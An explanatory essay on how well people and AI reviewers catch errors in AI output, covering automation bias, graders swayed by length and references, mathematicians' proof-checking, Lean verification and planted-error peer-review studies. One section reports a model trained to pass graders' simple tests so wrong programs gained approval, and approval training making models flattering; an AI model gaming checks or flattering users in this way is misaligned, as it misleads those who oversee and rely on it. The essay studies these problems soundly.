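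The course did not fully protect these physicians from ChatGPT's errors, even though they had over 12 minutes per case. But the trial can't show that they knew the right diagnoses, because nobody worked without ChatGPT. The comparison group received correct recommendations, so the gap may come partly from these physicians lacking that help and only partly from their abandoning correct diagnoses.

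### Length, formality and references

Graders who don't check an answer's content must judge it by something else, and style and layout are the easiest to judge. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three evaluators to assess answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The first round used 10 questions about real events, the second used 7 everyday problems, and the third used 6 questions designed to mislead, many of them about things that don't exist. The evaluators didn't know which chatbot had written an answer or how the others had scored it.

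Evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or made up. In the first round, a user planning a trip to see Japan's cherry blossoms said they could only travel in mid-May. One chatbot suggested three blossom festivals held at other times of the year and only mentioned at the end that the blossoms would mostly be over. Evaluators rarely objected to misplaced information like this. In the third round, a chatbot correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then listed changes related to it. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

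The scoring forms didn't prevent this. The first form asked for separate scores on criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance, but evaluators often mixed them up, for example by marking an answer down on correctness because it was short. Oliveira and colleagues think the scores mostly reflected an overall impression. One answer about a train journey got the lowest score for relevance from one evaluator, a middling score from another and the highest from the third.

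This evidence is thin because all three evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their scores belonged to the research team, and the study describes patterns without giving a detection rate. The evaluators were also academics in communication technology, so they weren't specialists in most of what they were judging. Oliveira and colleagues do cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. In a review of the medical literature, Sánchez called it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

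Length and references are evidence of care when a person writes a report, because someone who writes a detailed report with 30 references has usually done some reading. But a language model can produce both in seconds, so a specialist who has spent years reading human work may rely on signs of quality that no longer mean much.

### Models trained to win approval

The problem gets worse if developers train a model to pass the shortcut checks that graders use. The programming task set by Wen and colleagues illustrates this better than their disputed reading task. The graders were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python. They could run the programs and write their own tests, and they earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence.

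Graders who check programs mostly write a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the graders' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of programs that were correct barely changed. Graders accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

Graders spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a grader's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer self-contained parts, so graders relied more on testing when they might otherwise have followed the reasoning.

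The programming task has no passages, so it doesn't have the flaw that critics found in the reading task. However, it used only ten students and a small, now old model, and the training targeted a weakness the researchers had already identified. It shows what can happen when a model learns to get past a particular check, but not how often ordinary training has this result.

Training on human approval can also make models more agreeable. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and others found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Members of the general public noticed the flattery quickly, but a specialist grading a report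 that confirms their own view might find the same tendency harder to spot.

### When deferring is reasonable

Much of this behaviour is arguably reasonable, because when a system is usually right, people who insist on their own judgment will often make the results worse.

Deferring to the model is often the right choice for someone who just wants the best answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. On those cases, physicians with access to the model would probably have done better by deferring to it more. Medical Economics also reports that, across studies, when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person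 to double-check it lowered performance.

Specialists who can spot many of an AI's errors can still be more accurate if they defer to it. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and a specialist working alone gets 75% right. If their mistakes are independent, the specialist will disagree with 75 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and 225 of its 900 right ones, so the AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. Always deferring gives the specialist 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for overruling the AI whenever they disagree.

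This argument holds only if the AI is more accurate than the person on this kind of question and the person has no strong evidence about the particular case. The tissue experiments don't meet the first condition, since people alone classified about 97% of the samples correctly and the AI only 83%. The teacher experiment doesn't meet the second, because a grader's good record is a weak reason to accept a mark of 5 when four of the five answers on the page are correct. The Pakistani physicians have a better excuse, as they probably knew ChatGPT to be usually right about textbook cases, and nothing in their experience would have suggested that half of its recommendations contained serious errors.

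The objection fails for a checker whose job is to find the AI's errors. The organisation already has the AI's answers. A checker who defers every time returns the same 900 right and 100 wrong answers, so the organisation gains nothing from paying for the review. The AI's 90% record applies equally to all 1,000 answers, so only the checker's own examination can show which 100 are wrong.

A checker can also have good reason to flag an answer they think is probably right. If the specialist above flags all 300 disagreements for a second look, and the second look is always accurate, 75 errors will be corrected and accuracy will rise from 90% to 97.5%. Three in four flags will be on correct answers, but flagging is still worthwhile if correcting an error is worth more than four second looks. If the specialist instead overwrote the AI's answer in all 300 cases, accuracy would fall to 75%. The studies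 in which human double-checking did harm are therefore a good reason to limit a checker's power to overrule the AI, or to do without the checker, but they don't justify employing one who agrees with everything.

The calculation assumes that the specialist and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to go wrong on the same questions, the specialist will disagree with fewer of the AI's errors, and the rest will not get a second look. The calculation also assumes that the specialist forms an independent opinion of every answer, which is hard after reading a fluent argument.

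## How mathematicians check proofs and why they accept gaps

Mathematicians leave many steps of a proof unchecked, even though mathematics seems like the subject where plausible errors should be easiest to catch. A proof is meant to contain its own evidence, so a specialist who doubts a step can usually test it with pen and paper. Checking a proof is close to grading AI output, because the reader receives a finished argument and has to accept or reject it. Mathematicians have good reasons to skip steps when another mathematician wrote the proof, but some of those reasons are much weaker when an AI wrote it.

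### How a mathematician reads a proof

A reader can start by testing the theorem on simple cases, without reading the proof. If a theorem about all finite groups fails for one of the smallest groups, the proof must contain an error.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. They tended to look first at the overall plan, checking what the argument assumed, what it was meant to show, and whether an argument with that structure could prove the theorem. If a proof assumes its conclusion, a reader can reject it without studying the details. When the plan made sense, the mathematicians turned to the individual steps.

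To check those steps, they sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of their own, sometimes accepted an informal reason, and sometimes tried examples. To check that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, for instance, a reader might try 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 and 7 × 8 × 9 = 504, notice that one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, and accept the step. The examples help the reader see why the step is true, though they don't prove it.

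Published proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and mathematicians read them selectively. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians and described three approaches: reading line by line, reading in modules to work out what each block contributes and how the blocks fit together, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), a survey of 118 mathematicians in leading American departments, had largely similar results. The respondents said they commonly read published proofs for insight, such as a method they could reuse, rather than to check that the proofs were correct.

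Eye-tracking provides some evidence that doesn't depend on mathematicians' own accounts of how they read proofs. In 2012, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason each line follows from the one before. When Annie and John Selden tested eight undergraduates in 2003, the students did no better than chance at judging four number theory arguments without help.

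Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. In the eye-tracking data, the first pass through a proof averaged about half of the total reading time, which seems slow for skimming. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Proof Skimming*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that mathematicians often skimmed. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming*, replied that the reanalysis relied on an invalid assumption. The dispute may not matter much for research papers. Inglis and Alcock (2018) accept that the proofs they used were considerably shorter than real ones, so that first-year students could follow them, and note that 92% of the mathematicians in the 2014 survey said they skim.

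### Experts who disagree about a short proof

Even when mathematicians read every line, they don't always reach the same verdict. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a short argument in undergraduate calculus. The argument starts from the standard formula for integrating a power of x, with the constant chosen conveniently:

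∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c, for k ≠ −1

As k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x and the right-hand side approaches ln x + c. The argument's conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c.

The conclusion is correct, but the argument assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't always true. For example, a spike of height n and width 1/n always has an area of 1, but as n grows the function tends to zero everywhere, so the integral of the limit is 0. The assumption does hold for powers of x between two positive numbers, and a trained reader can prove it in a few lines, but the argument doesn't include that proof.

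The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether this was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict. Those who accepted it usually kept their view even after seeing another mathematician's objection. This suggests that many of them noticed the gap but didn't think it mattered. In signal detection terms, the mathematicians differed mainly in their criterion. Two mathematicians grading AI proofs may therefore pass different proportions of them even if both notice the same problems.

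Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed on accepting two textbook-style proofs and rejecting an argument from examples alone. They split over a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted. This shows that mathematicians recognise a normal proof, but the study didn't test whether they would spot a false step in something that looks like one.

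### Why readers accept gaps

Strictly speaking, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, attributes this definition to David Hilbert and adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written that way. Mathematicians write something closer to a transparent argument in which a reader can fill every gap, which is one of the descriptions of proof that Weber (2015) lists.

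In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes three kinds of gap. An inferential gap is a mistake, because the reasoning the author has in mind does not establish the conclusion. An enthymematic gap is a step the author has worked out but omitted to save space. An untraversed gap is a step the author has never worked through in detail. Fallis argues that mathematicians sometimes leave untraversed gaps on purpose, and that their colleagues accept this. A reader who sees "a routine calculation shows" can't tell from the text which kind of gap it is.

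Readers usually accept such a sentence because they believe they could do the calculation themselves. For *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs*, Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and found that referees' habits limit some kinds of intentional gap. A referee who can see how to fill a gap tends to let it pass, and one who can't may ask the author for more detail. This test of the referee's own knowledge works well if seeing how a step would go is a reliable sign that it does go that way. A sign error, for example, can easily get past a referee who correctly sees that the calculation is routine.

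Readers also accept a gap if the method has worked before. Someone who has seen an estimate work in twenty papers will expect it to work in the next one, and will usually be right. But the new problem may differ in a small detail that the method depends on.

Trust in the author matters too. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos asked students and researchers how persuasive they found certain arguments, and told only some of them who the author was. One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, supported the claim that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row. Both students and researchers found it more persuasive with his name on it. This may be reasonable, because the argument was heuristic rather than a proof, so a leading mathematician's belief in it was extra evidence. A complete proof leaves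 less room for such evidence, at least for someone who checks it.

Finally, each reader expects that others have checked the proof, or will. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in 2008 that many referees read the introduction and the results, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems fine. If ten readers each have an independent 10% chance of checking a given step, and checking always exposes an error, then an error in that step has a 35% chance of surviving. But if they all skip the steps that look routine, an error in one of those steps will survive however many such readers there are.

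Mathematicians have good reasons to accept gaps. A proof with every step written out would be so long that readers would lose sight of the idea, which is often what they need. Readers can also have a lot of evidence for a theorem without checking every line if they understand why it ought to be true, know several cases where it holds and can see how to repair small slips. Mathematicians also build on each other's theorems, and a false one tends to cause problems in later work.

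That argument justifies belief in theorems better than belief in their proofs. A flawed proof often has a true conclusion, which may be enough for a mathematician who wants to use the result. But a grader who has to decide whether an AI's text proves its theorem can't rely on evidence that the theorem is true.

### Voevodsky's error and Hales's referees

Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, described how this system failed with his own work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem relating two kinds of mathematical object, infinity-groupoids and homotopy types. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper with a counterexample to the theorem, but he could not point to the faulty step in its proof, so it was unclear whether the error was in his paper or theirs. Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations.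 Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged them on it, and Voevodsky went on believing it until 2013.

A second error worried Voevodsky more. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on a paper he had written in 1993, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be salvaged as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars without noticing the error. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He later found a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for his purposes. The results that depended on the original lemma survived, so people who defend accepting gaps can cite this case as well as people who object to it.

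The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture tried to check everything. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales announced his proof in 1998, with roughly 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, assigned twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the main part of the proof in 2005.

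These referees had expertise and far more time than most graders get. They struggled partly because many of the steps were calculations that people can't check by reading. But they were clear about what they had failed to verify, and most paper acceptances don't include that information. Hales then led a project to write the entire proof in a form that computers could check, which his team finished in 2014.

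### Errors in published papers

Nobody knows how many published proofs are wrong, but the available counts are not reassuring. Bernstein, a cryptographer who collects examples of failed proofs, quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who read 51 reviews of mathematical papers written by the algebraist George Bergman and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. The sample is small, and Bergman was an unusually careful reader. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* discusses errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went undetected for many years, and an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further mistakes.

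AI systems have made larger counts possible. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes one in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples to them. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity, though Gehrunger doesn't say whether people or other models did the verifying.

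| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: clear intent, but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A search for counterexamples can find false theorems but not flawed proofs of true ones, so these figures probably understate the number of faulty proofs. But many of the edge cases are probably mistakes an experienced reader would correct automatically, such as a forgotten condition that some number isn't zero.

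The fall in major errors coincided with a rise in AI use. In the later period, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found, but he also mentions that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. The data can't separate these explanations. The later rate is also based on only two papers with major errors out of 137, so the true rate could plausibly be under 1% or as high as 5%.

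Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, observes that many errors known to experts are never written down. A newcomer to a field may therefore trust a proof that experts know is wrong. Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. He also tried it on his own 2023 paper, where it found a mistake that his co-author had pointed out to him months earlier.

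His experience also shows that checking an objection is much easier than checking a proof. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But a confirmed objection settles only that one point, and he can't tell how many errors the AI overlooked in the papers it didn't flag.

### When an AI writes the proof

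On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published results from an unreleased model, which used on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

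OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer regard repairs on this scale as normal in research mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Some of the revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or updated an out-of-date citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, 2026).

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny proportion, but one day of scrutiny isn't enough to establish an error rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a closer review of fewer papers, in which the developers of OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026)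 adds that the main conclusions survived revision. Even so, a grader who had passed the original texts as correct proofs would have been wrong about all 11.

The usual reasons for accepting a gap don't all apply to AI-written papers. Readers can still ask whether they could fill the gap themselves, but this test is less useful if they use it instead of checking the step. When a competent mathematician writes that a calculation is routine, the reader learns that someone who can do the calculation thinks it works. A model can write the same thing whether or not it has done the calculation, and it can make a step look like a familiar method even where the method doesn't apply.

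Referees can also learn less from good exposition than they used to, for the same reason that length and references are less informative in AI-written reports. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open-source models, describes the problems in AI-assisted mathematics papers as harder to spot on the surface.

Readers can trust other people who have checked a proof instead of trusting its author. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena blog, 2026), Kevin Buzzard recalls doing this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and included statements from mathematicians who had seen the argument early and believed it. Buzzard knew many of them and trusted a few. Relying on them worked for one spectacular result that specialists were eager to read.

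Doing this for 722 manuscripts would be much harder. If each one took a specialist two weeks to certify, the whole collection would take one person nearly 28 years. The manuscripts also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that relied on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result at the time. If a referee accepts those results because somebody else will check them, that checking may not have started.

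Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they may miss the same errors as the author. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript about a conjecture of Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Three clean reviews from closely related models gave much less assurance here than three independent ones would have. The account doesn't include OSVerify's false alarms, so it can't show how good the system is overall.

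### What a proof checker settles

With a proof checker, readers don't have to trust the author on individual steps. Lean, the most widely used checker in current AI mathematics, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. It doesn't accept "clearly" or "by a similar argument" in place of a step, and it checks the last page as thoroughly as the first. If the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts had broken a step in a formalised proof, Lean would have rejected that proof.

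In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read it, explain it to each other, simplify the proof, and use the theorem elsewhere. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that formal verifications of computer programs didn't deserve the same confidence, because they would be so long and tedious that nobody would do any of this with them. They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no formal procedure can guarantee that the written specification captures it.

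The history of the Kepler proof counts against their first argument. The social process ended with the referees exhausted and unable to settle whether the proof was correct, and a machine check then settled it. A proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof even if nobody wants to read it. Their first argument is stronger as a point about understanding, because a certificate that a theorem is true may teach mathematicians very little about why it is true. Their second argument applies directly to Lean. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

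The mismatch can be small and easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers can't go below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n looks obviously true, but it therefore fails when n is 0. Worse, if the statement includes conditions that nothing can satisfy, the theorem is trivially true and a very short proof will pass. A checker also needs to confirm that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or contain a placeholder for a missing part, though software can list these.

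Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. One of the October results restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for manipulation. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calculates that a person checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The advantage is smaller when a statement relies on longer or newer definitions, because the reader has to check those too.

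Specialists still get formal statements wrong surprisingly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that were translated into Lean by hand and approved by reviewers who knew both the mathematics and Lean. Three later AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations, or 22%. This isn't the share of mistakes that the reviewers missed, because it leaves out the ones they caught. For another seven theorems, the audits found that the original published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

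Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs, which left more than 200 of the 372 to ordinary reading. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the other results matched the original problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint arguing that parts of another OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, do not correspond faithfully to their Lean versions. Rerunning Lean can't resolve that objection, so someone has to compare the English with the code.

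## How many planted errors expert reviewers find

Nobody knows how many errors referees miss in mathematics, because there is no complete list of the errors in a real paper. In the 1990s, researchers at medical journals avoided this problem by sending the journals' regular reviewers manuscripts with planted errors. On average, reviewers mentioned between a quarter and a third of the serious planted errors.

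Reviewing these papers is fairly close to grading a long AI-written report, since the reviewer has to find what is wrong with a finished technical document. The main differences are that people wrote the papers and that reviewers comment on whatever they think matters rather than judging each claim. The experiments counted only hits, so we can't calculate d′.

### Three experiments at medical journals

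Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They tested whether reviewers would find more if the journal hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied, just over half of those invited, commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither change made a difference, and the group averages all fell between 1.7 and 2.1.

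William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fake manuscript about a trial of propranolol for migraine and planted ten major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to every reviewer for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and received 203 reviews. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest experiment was also at the *BMJ*. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed reviews of three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. They started with 607 reviewers, some of whom dropped out. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper.

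| Experiment | Reviews | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 3 to 4 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418–522 | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 418–522 | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 418–522 | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

The *BMJ* reviewers were better at noticing biased randomisation (assigning patients to treatments in a way that could favour one group) than any other type of error, and worse at noticing errors about the study's context. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned the biased randomisation. Randomisation is one of the first things anyone trained to read clinical trials checks, whereas judging a study's context probably takes knowledge that the manuscript doesn't supply.

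Reviewers can reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of spotting each of nine errors, they will miss all nine only 4% of the time. In Baxt's experiment, only 15 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to accept the paper. But if a report has a single serious error, seven in ten graders with the same detection rate would miss it and pass the report.

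Adding reviewers helps less than their average detection rate suggests. Three independent reviewers who each had a 30% chance of finding any given error would together find 66% of the errors. But real errors vary in difficulty. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 10% chance of finding each error in the harder half, the average would still be 30%, but three reviewers would find only 57%. Most of the errors they missed would be the hard ones, which an organisation most needs help with.

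### A day of training

The *BMJ* experiment mainly tested whether training improves reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly divided the reviewers into three groups and sent them all the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. Another received similar material to study at home, and the control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

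| Average major errors found, of nine | No training | Workshop | Home study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Trained reviewers found nearly one more error than untrained reviewers in the second paper. In the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple testing, and they concluded that the benefit had disappeared.

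On average, though, trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. They may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find without training. Over half of the original gap remained, so a small lasting benefit is still possible. Even soon after training, reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

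It's also unclear whether the training made reviewers more perceptive or just more critical. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Papers this bad deserved rejection, but the study would have needed to include a sound paper to test whether training also made reviewers more likely to reject good work.

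Later reviews of the evidence also found little or no benefit from training reviewers. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials, with 616 reviewers, that tested courses, feedback from editors and mentoring by senior reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of the reviewers' reports, though the results varied a lot between trials.

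Short courses may not give reviewers enough training. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may also differ in other ways. Still, the finding is consistent with the studies of doctors, in which the residents who best resisted wrong AI estimates had spent years on the relevant specialty.

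### Checking papers with the data and code

Journal reviewers often see only the manuscript. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) also gave researchers the data and code, and seven hours to check them. The errors were coding errors in published social science papers, not planted ones. The project's leaders had found them during earlier work and had not yet made them public.

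At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team had to reproduce a chosen result from one paper, look for errors, and suggest and run up to two robustness tests. The organisers randomly assigned teams to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as they liked, or to let ChatGPT lead. Members of AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

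Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could, in theory, affect the claims being tested. A wrongly defined outcome variable would qualify.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

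Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the errors by where they occurred. AI-assisted teams did as well as human-only teams at finding data preparation errors, such as incorrectly merged datasets. They found about 0.6 fewer regression analysis errors per team and 0.3 fewer transcription errors, such as a coefficient of 0.034 in the paper where the code produces −0.034, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. AI-led teams found 0.9 fewer regression analysis errors and 0.7 fewer transcription errors per team than human-only teams, and both differences were significant.

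Teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. Based on the adjusted differences between groups, human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The human-only teams missed this many even though each had three researchers, the code and most of a day to work. But they also had other tasks, could leave early and received no reward for finding errors, unlike in the ERROR programme, which pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers.

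These shares also weaken the case that ChatGPT made its users worse at checking. Human-only teams were four points ahead of AI-assisted teams, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 points in their favour to 5 points against them. The human-only advantage on major errors was also concentrated in teams using Stata, a statistics program. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that strong coders may have tried harder without AI, while those with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it.

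Unlike the medical-journal experiments, this one recorded false reports. The average team reported about 1.9 real errors and 0.7 false ones, so roughly a quarter of its reports were mistaken. The three groups didn't differ reliably on this. The AI-led teams' main problem was finding very few real errors, not reporting many false ones.

The experiment provides little evidence on how much expertise helps. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the seniority of each team's members but didn't study its effect in their main analysis. They also compared AI-assisted teams by their experience with AI. More experienced teams seemed to find errors faster, but the evidence was weak, and the comparison concerns familiarity with ChatGPT more than knowledge of economics or statistics. The AI results are also dated because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though this doesn't affect the human-only teams' miss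 rate.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Researchers have since run similar tests on AI reviewers, sometimes with people for comparison. In an early example from OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (June 2024), McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, paid to review code, then looked for the bugs, as did several models, including CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained to write critiques. The models caught more of the bugs than the people did.

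This comparison is closer to grading AI output than the medical journal studies are, because an AI had written the code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human's 63% of the time, but that doesn't show how many of the errors either critique caught.

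More recent AI systems can review a whole scientific paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven systems review them between March and June 2026. The number of errors caught ranged from 30, by a commercial product called Reviewer3, to 71, by GPT-5.5, which cost about 30 cents per paper. Together, the systems caught 93, so they often missed different errors.

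All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain, because there is no false sentence to notice.

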